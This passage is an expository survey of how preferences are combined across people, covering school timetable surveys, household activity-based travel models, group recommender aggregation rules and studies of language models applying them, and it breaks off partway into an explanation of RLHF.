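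INFORMS reports that a majority approved of the changes. Patel gives an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, only slightly above neutral. The two results are compatible, because the average hides large differences:

| Start time at the school | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parent's first choice | 4.09 |
| Parent's second choice | 2.73 |
| Parent's third choice | 1.84 |

If these three groups together produced the overall average, between 39% and 63% of the parents must have got their first choice. The disagreement in Boston's survey was therefore present in San Francisco too. Adjusting for which groups were more likely to respond barely changed the average, but the adjustment can't correct for satisfied and dissatisfied parents in the same group responding at different rates.

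The survey is evidence that most families could live with the new times, but it is weaker evidence that the interactive method made those times popular. It left out families whose children were all in high school, and it took place a year after the change, when people had had time to adjust. Its questions, like those in Boston's survey, each covered only one school's start time.

### Replacing the spreadsheet with an AI agent

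San Francisco's officials needed researchers to build their spreadsheet. A language model connected to optimisation software might let people explore timetables just by describing what they want. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested such agents on a small version of San Francisco's problem, with ten schools, three start times and 59,049 possible timetables.

Other language models played the parents, principals and officials. Each had a hidden utility function with three parts: the start time at one school, a limit on how many students started at once, and a limit on the average change from current times. Half had instructions to speak vaguely ("mornings are hard for families") and half to give precise targets. They could also check each proposed timetable against their utility function. In some versions the check showed only whether the timetable was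 the best possible, and in others it also showed which of their preferences the timetable met.

Combining 109 utility functions with two ways of speaking and two kinds of feedback gave 436 simulated people. Each talked to eight versions of the agent, for a total of 3,488 conversations. The table shows the results for the most structured design using GPT-4.1. A score of 1 means the person got the highest possible utility.

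| Type of interaction | Average score | Share reaching the highest utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (default timetable) | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| One message and one reply | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| One message that tried to include everything relevant | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Full conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Drossman and colleagues conclude that conversation helps people discover preferences they would not have mentioned at first. For example, a simulated parent might ask for a later start, then object to crowding only after seeing a timetable that caused it. But the simulated people could also check whether they had reached the best possible timetable and keep going if they hadn't. Real parents can't check this, so conversation may help them less.

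The agent's design also affected the success rate. A general-purpose chatbot that wrote its own code succeeded in 31.4% of conversations. Giving it a description of the problem and running the optimisation software automatically raised this to 50.2%, and presenting the results as readable timetables raised it to 54.8%. The best design replaced free-form code with four fixed tools and succeeded in 65.1% of conversations. These tools prevented errors like one in which an agent offered to leave some schools without a start time, and a simulated principal agreed because it couldn't see the problem.

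With the newer GPT-5, the basic chatbot's success rate rose to 44.7%, compared with 63.3% for the best design. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a specialised design may now have a smaller advantage.

The fixed tools also limit which preferences the agent can represent. The agent can use them to require or forbid a start time at one school, change the weights on crowding and disruption, cap either one, or remove an earlier restriction. It can't use them to require two schools to open within half an hour of each other. A parent who wanted this would have to choose one time for each school, which rules out other combinations that would suit the family just as well. An agent that writes its own code could add this constraint, but with a greater risk of mistakes.

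The study doesn't test this case, because every simulated person cares about the start time at only one school. The study also uses each conversation to find the best timetable for one person. Drossman and colleagues deliberately built the utility functions around different ideal timetables, so a district that held all these conversations would still have to choose among the resulting timetables.

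## How do transport planners model a household's day?

Before a city adds a bus route or widens a road, its planners usually forecast how people will travel. Much of a person's day depends on who else in the household has the car, collects the children, or is free for dinner. Like the designers of Boston's school timetable, planners can miss these connections by treating people separately. But they have decades of travel diaries that record what whole households did, and some models use them to estimate interaction terms.

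### From separate trips to whole days

The oldest forecasting models, called trip-based models, treat every trip as a separate unit. Planners later grouped linked trips into tours, and then developed activity-based models, which start from what people need to do during the day and derive their travel from that (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *Next-Generation Travel Demand Modeling with a Generative Framework for Household Activity Coordination*).

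Suppose a mother drives her son to school, goes on to work, and buys groceries on the way home. A trip-based model treats this as four unrelated trips. It could forecast that she will take an improved bus service from the school to her office, even though that would leave her car at the school. An activity-based model keeps the four trips together, so in its forecasts she either has the car all day or doesn't.

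*Practical Activity-Based Model Development and Deployment* (Balakrishna, Sundaram and Slavin, 2026) describes the usual steps. Planners first create a synthetic population, a list of imaginary residents whose ages, jobs and households match the census. The model then forecasts each household's activities and fills in the times, places and means of travel. Finally, it puts all the trips on the road and transit network, calculates the congestion, and repeats the process with the new travel times.

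Many planning agencies still keep a trip-based model for official use. Balakrishna and his co-authors, who work for a company that sells transport software, report that activity-based models often take two or three times as long to run, and that some need a terabyte of memory.

Rezvany, Hillel and Bierlaire (2025) write in *Household activity scheduling* that most activity-based models simulate each person's day independently of everyone else's.

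### How much do households travel together?

In surveys from New York and Columbus, Ohio, in the late 1990s, between a third and a half of weekday tours involved some joint travel by members of the same household, according to earlier research cited in *Modeling household activity–travel interactions as parallel constrained choices* (Gliebe and Koppelman, 2005). Newer figures measure different things.

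| Survey | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Columbus, late 1990s | Weekday tours | A third to a half included joint household travel |
| Seattle area, 1989–1997 | Weekdays of households with two related adults | On 23%, the adults shared an activity or a ride |
| United States, 2017 | Activities | Under 15% involved more than one household member |
| England, 2018 | Activities outside the home, in two-adult households | 59% were joint |
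| United States, 2022 | People per trip in household vehicles | 1.5 on average, and 2.1 in vans |

Gliebe and Koppelman calculated the Seattle figure themselves. It is lower partly because they counted only interactions between the two adults, which excludes a father driving his daughter to school. The 2017 figure comes from Liao and colleagues, the English one from Rezvany and colleagues, and the 2022 one from the U.S. Department of Energy's *FOTW #1333, March 11, 2024*.

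The English figure needs some caution. Rezvany and colleagues also found that couples made only 8% of trips to joint activities together, which would mean they almost always travel separately to things they do together. But the study counted a trip as joint only if both partners recorded the same start time, duration, purpose, means of travel, origin and destination, so small differences between the partners' diaries could hide many shared trips. None of the newer figures counts tours, so they can't show whether joint travel has become less common since the 1990s.

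### Five people and 243 combinations

The Atlanta Regional Commission, the area's planning agency, forecasts the days of all household members at once with a coordinated daily activity pattern model. Bradley and Vovsha (2005), in *A model for joint choice of daily activity pattern types*, developed this kind of model. It gives each person one of three types of day, which the documentation for a widely used open-source version, ActivitySim's *Coordinated Daily Activity Pattern*, defines as follows:

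- **Mandatory (M):** the person travels to work, school or university, and may go elsewhere too.
- **Non-mandatory (N):** the person goes out, but only for other reasons, such as shopping or visiting friends.
- **Home (H):** the person doesn't leave home.

With three possibilities for each person, a household of five has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations. Each combination is a simplified joint outcome, and its utility is

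V = individual terms + two-person terms + three-person terms + whole-household term

The individual terms depend on things like a person's age and job. The others are interaction terms. In Atlanta, for example, a combination gets a bonus if two workers stay at home, and a penalty if a worker has a mandatory day while a preschool child is at home.

Consider a mother, a father and a toddler, who together have 27 combinations. The following numbers are invented, but the two-person terms have the same signs as Atlanta's. A day at work scores 4 for the mother and 3 for the father. A day at daycare, which counts as mandatory, scores 3 for the toddler. Staying home scores 0 for everyone, and going out for other reasons scores −1. The interaction terms are:

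- −2 for each parent who works while the toddler is at home
- +1 if both parents are at home
- −6 if both parents work while the toddler is at home
- +0.5 if the whole household is at home

On a normal day, the best plan is for the parents to work and the toddler to go to daycare, which scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. If the toddler is ill and has to stay home, nine combinations remain. The table shows the four in which neither parent goes out for other reasons.

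| Parents' plan | Individual terms only | Adding two-person terms | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| Mother works, father stays home | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Father works, mother stays home | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Both stay home | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

With all the terms, the father stays home. Without the three-person term, both parents go to work and leave a sick toddler alone. Changing the penalty for each working parent would not solve this, because both go to work if it is below 3 and both stay home if it is above 3. The parents need exactly one of them at home, which in this example takes a term that covers all three people.

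The model gives each combination a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, then draws one at random. The combination with the highest utility is therefore not always chosen, and similar households can have different days. Here the probability is 38% that the father stays home and the mother works, 23% that both stay home, and less than 1% that both work.

In larger households, ActivitySim includes up to five people in the joint choice, starting with workers and then the youngest children. Atlanta's planners simulate anyone else afterwards, taking the first five people's days as given.

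The agency reports an extremely strong correlation between how members of the same household spend their days, in data from Columbus, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. This is good evidence that forecasting each member's day separately would be wrong, but weaker evidence about what people want. The diaries would look the same whether two workers stayed home to enjoy a day off together or because a snowstorm closed both offices.

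### School runs and shared rides

After choosing the types of day, Atlanta's model schedules work and school, then searches for times when several members are free to go out together. On a fully joint tour, everyone leaves and returns together and does the same things on the way. The model gives the whole group one destination and one means of travel, which works well for a family trip to the cinema.

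However, the model determines who comes along by making a yes-or-no choice for each household member, one at a time. The agency acknowledges that this simplification can overlook connections between those choices. For example, a father might go to the cinema only if his wife goes too.

Fully joint tours make up just over half of joint travel. The rest includes driving children to school and carpooling to work. Atlanta's model covers these trips only implicitly, by including a shared ride among each person's travel options. It can therefore forecast that a child gets a ride to school without requiring any particular parent to leave the house at that time.

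Balakrishna and colleagues note that some planners correct a model's results afterwards, changing how a child gets to school if no adult was available to drive. Their own model checks for a driver first, and allows the child a ride only if the household has a non-working adult with a licence or a working adult with flexible enough hours. A working parent can make a separate trip or stop at the school on the way to work, and the model adjusts the parent's schedule if necessary.

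Data also limit what planners can include in a model. *Design Features of Activity-Based Microsimulation Models* describes a model for the Dallas–Fort Worth area that assigns the school run to one parent. The model can't represent a parent dropping off several children at different schools. It omits joint activities between adults because the area lacked good data on them.

### Planning the day as one optimisation problem

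The models so far make a household's decisions in stages. The household activity pattern problem, which the transport researcher Will Recker introduced in 1995, instead treats the whole day as a single choice. It resembles the problem of routing a fleet of delivery vans. According to *Black box behavioural modelling* (2025), the household has a fixed list of activities and looks for the least burdensome way to travel to them. The original version did not account for how much people valued the activities.

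Rezvany and colleagues include that value. In their model, a household chooses the set of schedules with the highest

U(household) = w₁U(S₁) + w₂U(S₂) + …

where S₁ is the first member's schedule and w₁ is that member's weight. This is the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem again. Each member gains utility from taking part in activities and loses some for travelling, for starting too early or too late, and for spending too much or too little time on them. The interaction terms are inside the members' own utilities, which can rise or fall when they do something together or escort someone else.

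Other connections enter as constraints:

- If two people do something together, they must be in the same place for the same period.
- A car can't move without an adult from the household, or carry more people than it has seats.
- If a child needs a ride, one adult's schedule must include the trip at the right time.

Rezvany and colleagues applied the model to the 2018 English diaries of 1,917 two-adult households. They gave both adults equal weight and allowed joint activities only for leisure. Since nobody can list every possible day, they generated nine plausible alternatives for each day a household recorded, and estimated the utilities that best explained the household's choice. They then simulated 130 households held out of the estimation, and compared the results with those of a model that treated the adults separately. The table shows average durations in hours and minutes.

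| Activity | Diaries | Separate model | Household model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 7:15 | 6:57 | 7:20 |
| Leisure | 2:13 | 3:13 | 2:07 |
| Shopping | 1:27 | 1:49 | 1:31 |
| Education | 0:40 | 0:55 | 0:31 |
| Personal business | 0:53 | 1:15 | 1:28 |

The household model is closer for everything except personal business, and much closer for leisure. But unlike the separate model, it also values each activity separately for full-time workers, part-time workers and people without jobs. Some of the improvement may come from that difference rather than from the links between partners.

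The household model produced slightly too much joint leisure, 67% of leisure time compared with 60% in the diaries. It also scheduled some couples' outings together early in the morning before work. Rezvany and colleagues suggest that this happened because both partners were free then and the model had no term for people's preference for going out in the evening.

The estimated value of joint leisure is 3.76 for households without a car, about the same for those with one, and only 0.89 for those with two or more. Rezvany and colleagues suggest that a second car makes it easier to lead separate lives. If so, some of the apparent value of joint leisure in households with one car or none may just reflect the difficulty of going anywhere separately.

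### Learning coordination from data

Bhat, Goulias and colleagues faced a different problem, the number of combinations. In *A Household-Level Activity Pattern Generation Model* (2011), they calculate that with three people and three kinds of activity, a conventional model that lists every possible set of activities and participants would need more than two million alternatives. Their model, built for Southern California, needs only 22. It treats "mother and son go shopping" and "mother goes shopping alone" as separate items, and the household can divide its time among any number of items. Because each item specifies who takes part, adding up the items' utilities can capture the value of doing things together.

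More recent models learn the connections with less guidance from planners. Liao and colleagues trained a neural network called DeepCAM on the 2017 US national travel survey, which covers about 130,000 households. An earlier network generates a day's schedule for the head of the household, and DeepCAM then fills in everyone else's day in 15-minute blocks, using that schedule and all the members' characteristics.

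DeepCAM's results match the survey closely. The difference between their distributions, on a measure where 0 means identical, was 0.005 for activity types and 0.002 for start times. DeepCAM also reproduced who does what with whom, such as spouses shopping together, though it included children too often in rare activities like caring for others.

Liao and colleagues then simulated traffic for a million residents of the Los Angeles region. On an 8.5-mile stretch of the I-405 freeway, the average error was 6.11% for speed and 9.07% for the number of vehicles. Across the region, hourly freeway mileage differed by 9.8% on average from the regional planning agency's forecasts, and the pattern of origins and destinations had a similarity of 0.97 to the agency's, where 1 is a perfect match. These two regional figures measure agreement with another model, not with actual travel. Liao and colleagues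 didn't report how well the simulation would have done without coordination between household members, so the traffic results don't show how much coordination matters.

A system that generates the head's day first can still produce the right mix of household days, for example by making a toddler more likely to be home when the father is. The order matters more when planners want to predict how households would respond to a change. If daycares closed for a week and the father was the head of the household, the system would settle his day before the toddler's, so the closure might rearrange the mother's day but not his.

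The choice of head is also debatable. Liao and colleagues choose the head by age, employment, driving licence, access to a car and gender, citing evidence that employed men and main car users often have more influence. In Seattle, Gliebe and Koppelman also found that workers had more influence, but that joint decisions gave more weight to women's preferences in households with very young children.

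Another approach uses language models. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) produces diaries one person at a time and leaves out joint trips. In *PEMAND* (Sun, Sameen and colleagues, 2026), a separate AI agent plays each household member. The agents first make proposals independently, and the system adds these up or takes a majority vote. The agents then discuss the result for several rounds, while another agent rejects statements that don't fit a member's profile or ignore limits such as the number of cars. If they still disagree, the median or the majority decides. Sun and colleagues report that this method predicts household trips and house moves better than existing methods. This supports using it for forecasting, but the predictions could be correct even if the simulated conversation doesn't resemble the family's real one.

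### What would this change for public transport?

Household connections could affect forecasts for buses and trains in several ways, most clearly through cost. Suppose a return bus ticket costs $5 per person, and driving into town and parking costs $12 however many people are in the car.

| People travelling | Bus | Car | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $12 | Bus |
| 2 | $10 | $12 | Bus |
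| 3 | $15 | $12 | Car |
| 4 | $20 | $12 | Car |

A model that compares each person's ticket with the full cost of the car would predict that a family of four takes the bus, when on cost alone they would drive. Cutting all fares by 20% would still leave the family paying $16 for the bus, but an $11 family ticket would make it cheaper than driving. A model of individuals could get the right answer by dividing the cost of the car among its passengers, but only if it had data on who was travelling together. Atlanta's joint tours provide that information for family outings.

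Survey data suggest such groups make a minority of car trips, since the average car trip in 2022 carried 1.5 people. They may matter more in larger households. In the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area, the Metropolitan Council's *Vehicle Ownership and Use* shows that the distance a household drives rises only slightly with each person beyond the third. Shared rides are one likely reason, though another is that children can't drive.

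School runs can also limit when and how a parent travels. Bhat and colleagues argue that a parent who drives a child to school in the morning rush hour is unlikely to travel later to avoid a congestion charge, even with flexible working hours. The charge would then reduce traffic less than predicted by a model that treats each person separately. By the same reasoning, a faster train to the office might attract few such parents, while a safe school bus could free them to take the train.

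The error can also go the other way. *A Multiple Discrete-Continuous Model for Independent- and Joint- Discretionary-Activity Participation Decisions* concludes that a policy aimed at one adult may also change what their spouse does. If one partner starts taking the train and the couple begin meeting in town after work, a forecast for that partner alone would miss the other's new trips.

Service hours raise a similar issue. For a couple who want to have dinner in town, a late-evening bus on the wife's route is more useful if the husband's route has one too. Surveying the passengers on each route about their own journeys would not show this.

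Some evidence suggests that companions' journeys affect where people go. In *Modeling joint eating-out destination choices incorporating group-level impedance*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked 57 people in the Tokyo area where they ate with different groups of family and friends. A model that used only the respondent's travel time gave the chosen area an average probability of 15.7%. Using the group's average travel time raised this to 23.4%. The sample was small, and Han and colleagues had to estimate how the companions travelled, but the improvement still suggests that a new train line's effect on one person's outings depends on where their friends and family live.

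There is little direct evidence about public transport. Bhat and colleagues argue their point about congestion charges but don't test it. Liao and colleagues checked their forecasts against freeway traffic, and Balakrishna and colleagues checked theirs against traffic counts and driving times. Rezvany and colleagues didn't estimate the effect of travel time or cost, because their data lacked precise locations. None of these studies checks household and individual forecasts against how passengers responded to a change in fares or bus services. There are good reasons to expect household connections to affect ridership, but these studies don't establish by how much, or whether ignoring them makes forecasts too high or too low overall.

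### Predicting a household's day and improving it

Even a perfect forecast would not show planners what households want. Suppose a mother leaves work early every day because the last bus from her son's school goes at three. A good model will predict this, but it may do so by assigning her a strong preference for short working days. Planners who use that preference to judge a new timetable will see little benefit in a later bus.

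In their model, Rezvany and colleagues assume that people would like to start each activity at the most common start time among people with the same employment status. This is reasonable for reproducing current behaviour, but a time can be common simply because shop hours, school hours or bus timetables leave people no better choice.

*Spatial-Knowledge-Graph-Grounded LLM Agents for Neighborhood Livability Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between modelling how people travel and modelling how daily life in a neighbourhood feels to them. A place that is convenient for an adult living alone can be hard for a family with children, because coordinating everyone's trips takes so much work. A travel model might count the family's extra trips accurately but not measure how burdensome they are.

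The weights also have a different purpose in the two tasks. Rezvany and colleagues describe a member's weight as their relative power in household decisions. If one partner usually gets the car, a forecast should reflect that. Balakrishna and colleagues' model gives full-time workers priority for the household's vehicles for the same reason. But a planner who used those weights to decide which bus routes would help most would give the least value to the journeys of the person without the car, who may need the bus most.

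## How do recommender systems choose for a group?

Travel models forecast what a household will do, while recommender systems, which suggest things like films, restaurants and holidays, can also change what it does. Developers designed most recommender systems for individuals, but people often use them together. According to the audience measurement company Nielsen, people in American homes watch 47% of their television with at least one other person.

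Households create two separate problems for these systems. Several people may use one account at different times, and several people may want to choose something together.

### Several people behind one account

Suppose a mother and her son share a streaming account. She rates documentaries 5 out of 5 and cartoons 1, and he does the reverse. Both give quiz shows 3.5. A system that treats them as one user averages their ratings to 3 for both documentaries and cartoons, so it recommends quiz shows, which neither of them likes best. If the mother rates three times as many programmes as her son, the averages become 4 for documentaries and 2 for cartoons, and the system recommends documentaries even when he is the one watching.

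*How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) describes a man who shared a Netflix account with a relative and found his recommendations irrelevant because the relative's preferences were mixed in with his own.

*Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) says that recommender systems usually handle shared accounts by working out which activity belongs to which person and then making recommendations for each. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) found that a single profile predicted the ratings on two-person accounts poorly, and that predictions improved when the system used information about who was in the household.

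A later version, *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014), tried to detect shared accounts from ratings alone. The method looks for more than one consistent pattern in how an account's ratings depend on a film's characteristics. It could flag about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user. Even this partial success raises a privacy concern, since people who share an account may not want a company to know who lives with them.

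Identifying the people who share an account doesn't reveal who is watching at the moment. One solution is to list some of each person's likely favourites, so that a mother or her son can find something when watching alone. But when they watch together, the list includes documentaries he dislikes and cartoons she dislikes. Separating their histories can also discard useful information, because a film they watched together is evidence of what they like as a pair.

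### Three people choosing one film

Suppose three family members want to watch a film together, and each has separately rated three films out of 10. Film X got 9, 9 and 2, film Y got 6 from everyone, and film Z got 5 from everyone. The table shows how some common aggregation rules would score the films.

| Rule | Score for each film | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Sum of the ratings | 20 | 18 | 15 | X |
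| Least misery | Lowest rating | 2 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Most pleasure | Highest rating | 9 | 6 | 5 | X |
| Multiplicative | Product of the ratings | 162 | 216 | 125 | Y |
| Approval voting | Number of ratings above 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Y |
| Copeland | Majority wins against other films, minus losses | 2 | 0 | −2 | X |

The additive rule picks X, as does averaging the ratings, because two people's enthusiasm outweighs the third's dislike. Least misery picks Y because nobody would have a bad evening with it. Both choices are reasonable, and the ratings alone don't determine which is better.

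But suppose all three would choose Z for a family evening. None of them would enjoy it much alone, but they would enjoy watching it together and talking about it afterwards. No rule in the table selects Z. Everyone rated Y above Z, so any rule that respects unanimity must rank Y above Z.

The family's preference for Z is coupled but not irreducible. The original ratings didn't measure how much each person wanted to watch something with the other two. If the system asked each person to rate "the three of us watch this on Saturday", they might all give Z an 8 and leave their other ratings unchanged. Z would then have a sum of 24 and a lowest rating of 8, so both the additive rule and least misery would choose it.

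### How well do the rules predict real choices?

Testing the rules requires data on both what people wanted separately and what they chose together, and few datasets record both. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) used one with 282 people from several European universities. They first rated or ranked ten travel destinations alone. Then, in 79 groups of up to five, they discussed face to face which destination they would like to visit together, without seeing their earlier answers.

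The average rule was the most accurate of the fixed rules, predicting between 46% and 50% of the groups' choices. Random guessing would predict 10%. Ten people who saw each group's ratings and guessed its choice were right 37% of the time on average, and the best was right 46% of the time.

Emamgholizadeh and colleagues also trained a statistical model on some groups' choices and used it to predict other groups' choices. The model takes a group's combined scores for all ten destinations as input, so it can learn, for example, how often groups pick a close second. Its accuracy was almost 50%, slightly better than the average rule, but the researchers don't list this difference as statistically significant. Its advantage was larger when they removed some of the ratings, as would often happen in practice.

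*Observing User Behavior in Group Recommender* also found that a learned model predicted better than fixed rules. Its 200 students, in 60 groups, rated 11 European capitals and then agreed on their top two. The two studies may share some students, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

Even the best methods were wrong about half the time. Coupling may be one reason, since people rated the destinations before they formed their groups and couldn't take their companions into account. The discussion may also have changed people's minds, as it may have for couples in the lottery experiments. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

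The researchers had only 79 groups to train the model on, so they also created 1,200 artificial ones by shuffling which destination had which score. This made the model significantly more accurate, but it built in the assumption that groups respond only to the pattern of scores, regardless of what the options are. That assumption may be harmless for cities, but the family chooses Z because of the kind of film it is.

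### Learning from what a group has already chosen

Some systems treat a group as if it were a single user with its own history. If a family watches a certain kind of film together every Saturday, the system can learn to recommend more of them, even if no member would watch them alone. This requires data on which viewing was joint, and a new group has no history to learn from.

Other systems also use the members' individual histories and learn how much weight to give each person. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues report that one well-known system of this kind became less accurate for groups that had made only one choice together. Data on groups are generally hard to collect, but television is an exception. Chaney, Guiver and colleagues used more than 4 million logged household views to study how people adapt their preferences when watching with others (*A Large-scale Exploration of Group Viewing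 Patterns*).

**Weighting subsets of members.** Giving each member a weight can't represent two people who have little influence separately but a lot together. The Choquet integral can, because it gives a weight to every subset of the group. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback*, use it to combine ratings. With three people whose ratings, from lowest to highest, are r₁, r₂ and r₃, a film's score is

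r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) × w(the two keenest members) + (r₃ − r₂) × w(the keenest member)

The weight w is 1 for the whole group and 0 for nobody, and adding a member to a subset never lowers it. Film X therefore scores 2 + 7c, where c is the weight of the two people who gave it 9. The result depends on c:

- If c is 0, X scores 2, as under least misery.
- If c is 2/3, X scores 6.67, the average of its ratings.
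- If c is 1, X scores 9, as under most pleasure.

X beats Y if c, the joint weight of the two people who love X, is above 4/7. Suppose those two people are the parents. Each parent has a weight of 0.2 alone, but together they have a weight of 0.7, so X scores 6.9 and wins. If their joint weight were just the sum of their separate weights, 0.4, X would score 4.8 and lose.

The extra flexibility requires a lot more information. Besides the two fixed weights, a group of three needs 6 others, a group of five needs 30 and a group of ten needs 1,022. Someone has to set these weights or estimate them from past choices.

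The Choquet integral still ranks Z below Y. When everyone gives a film the same rating, that rating is its score whatever the weights are, so Y always gets 6 and Z always gets 5. The integral represents how members' influence combines, but it doesn't add anything for the pleasure of watching together. Nguyen and colleagues report improvements in satisfaction and fairness, but they calculate both from individual ratings. By their measure of satisfaction, a system that recommended Z would score lower than one that recommended Y.

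### Modelling how tastes change in company

*A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups* (Mokhtari and Smits, September 2026) comes closer to solving this problem. Its system learns two profiles for each person, one from what they choose alone and one from what they choose in groups. If all three family members tend to watch films like Z with others, their group profiles can give Z a high score, and an ordinary aggregation rule can then select it.

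The system also uses the profiles to decide whose preferences come first. It measures how different a person's two profiles are and how varied their choices in groups have been. People who score high on both count as adaptable. In a mixed group, the system first makes a shortlist by applying least misery to the less adaptable members, so that none of them gets something they dislike. It then ranks the shortlist mainly by the average preferences of the adaptable members. Mokhtari and Smits give the example of a family choosing a film, where the children's preferences usually prevail over the parents'.

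The evaluation used simulated users and groups. The table shows how often the top 20 recommendations included something the group had chosen, for groups with an average of about 42 past choices.

| | Best fixed rule | Best system trained on group histories | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in the training data | 79.2% | 83.2% | 78.5% |
| New groups | 79.1% | Not applicable | 88.3% |

The new system did best with new groups, but it did slightly worse than a fixed rule with familiar ones. Its lead for new groups shrank to 41.6% against 40.0% when groups had only three or four past choices, and a fixed rule did better when individual histories were just as short.

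The simulation may also favour the system, because the simulated users included the same adaptable and less adaptable types that it looks for. Real people are more complicated. A father may watch cartoons with his children and horror films with his friends, but the system gives him the same profile in every group. It would find Z more reliably if he had a separate profile for each group, though each profile would be based on less data.

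### Can language models apply the rules?

A language model could let people describe what they want in conversation instead of filling in ratings. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) suggest that models could also detect conflicts and propose suitable aggregation rules. But most tests so far have given models tables of individual ratings.

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested four small models on 1,000 invented groups. Each group had two, four or eight members and between 5 and 50 options, for a total of 10 to 400 ratings. The prompt explained which rule to apply. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 56% to 83%, and all four became less accurate from about 100 ratings onwards. Across the models, accuracy was lowest for the least misery rule (58%) and highest for the most pleasure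 rule (82%).

The layout of the ratings also made a large difference. The table shows the accuracy of the best model, Phi-4, with 50 options.

| Number of ratings | Grouped by person | Grouped by option | Grouped by option, with three worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 74% | 93% |
| 200 | 24% | 53% | 92% |
| 400 | 16% | 40% | 71% |

Grouping by option probably helps because it puts the numbers the model has to add or compare next to each other. Ordinary code that applies the same rules makes no such errors, however large the group.

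Newer models are much more capable. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to apply the additive rule and least misery. They were right in all 1,500 trials. But each trial had only ten ratings, and Phi-4 was already almost perfect at that size, so the results don't show how the newer models would perform with 400 ratings.

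### Which rule does a model use when nobody specifies one?

Du's main experiment gave the models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In 1,200 of the cases, the additive rule and least misery led to different choices. In one of these, the first person gave option C a 1 and the second gave it a 9, while both gave option D a 4. The additive rule picks C because it has the higher sum, while least misery picks D because its lowest rating is higher. When Du let the models decide how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D.

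The table shows how often the models' recommendations matched the additive rule. Almost all the others matched least misery.

| Model | No instructions, invented ratings | No instructions, real film ratings | Model may choose, invented ratings | Model may choose, real film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
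| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

None of the models consistently followed either rule. When Du repeated the same prompt, the recommendation changed in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Two people who ask an assistant to pick a restaurant may therefore get a different compromise if they use another model or ask again.

Users may also not realise that there was a choice of rule. Without instructions about who should decide, the models went straight to a single recommendation in 93% to 98% of the cases where the rules disagreed. When the users said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off their preferences, Claude and Qwen always explained the alternatives and asked which approach to use, and GPT did so in 99.9% of cases. If both people had the same favourite, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%.

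Another option is to train a model to choose the rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) did this in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, using people's judgements of group recommendations. For each group, the model predicts how people would judge the results of six rules and selects the rule it predicts they would judge best. The researchers then asked 284 people to rate restaurant recommendations for invented groups of five on a scale from −3 to 3.

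| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members take turns choosing | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's advantage over turn-taking and the additive rule was small overall. It was clearest in groups split into two camps, where participants judged the model's choices significantly fairer than the additive rule's. The model can take several minutes per group because it generates 30 separate judgements. The participants were outsiders judging invented ratings, so the study doesn't show that real groups would be happier.

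None of the models in these tests had information about what people wanted to do together. A model told that Z is a good family film, and that the family is planning an evening in, might recommend it despite its low ratings. The tests don't show how often models would get this right.

### When a simple rule is enough

Fixed rules work well when the ratings already describe the joint outcome. If each person has rated "the three of us watch this on Saturday", the sum of the ratings includes the value of being together. A more complicated method might still be fairer or predict the group's choice better, but it isn't needed to find Z.

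Rules are also enough when a group's members want similar things and being together doesn't change what they want. Lubos and colleagues suggest that basic aggregation may be acceptable for close friends with shared tastes, but that it works less well in groups with conflicting preferences. When several reasonable rules pick the same option, it matters little which one a system uses. If a group meets regularly, taking turns is an easy way to share the compromises, and it did nearly as well as the trained model in the restaurant study.

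Some simple rules are easier to follow than others, however. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 271 people, whose understanding of group recommendations depended on which rule produced them. Adding a written explanation, with or without a chart, made no significant difference.

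## What does training on human feedback miss about groups?

Language models like those in the previous section learn much of their behaviour from people's judgements of their answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and the model is trained on a reward learned from those comparisons. Whether a model can learn a joint preference this way depends on what people compare and who does the comparing.

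### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** People write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. **Comparisons.** For about 33,000 prompts, people rank between four and nine of the model's responses. The rankings train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and gives them a single score.
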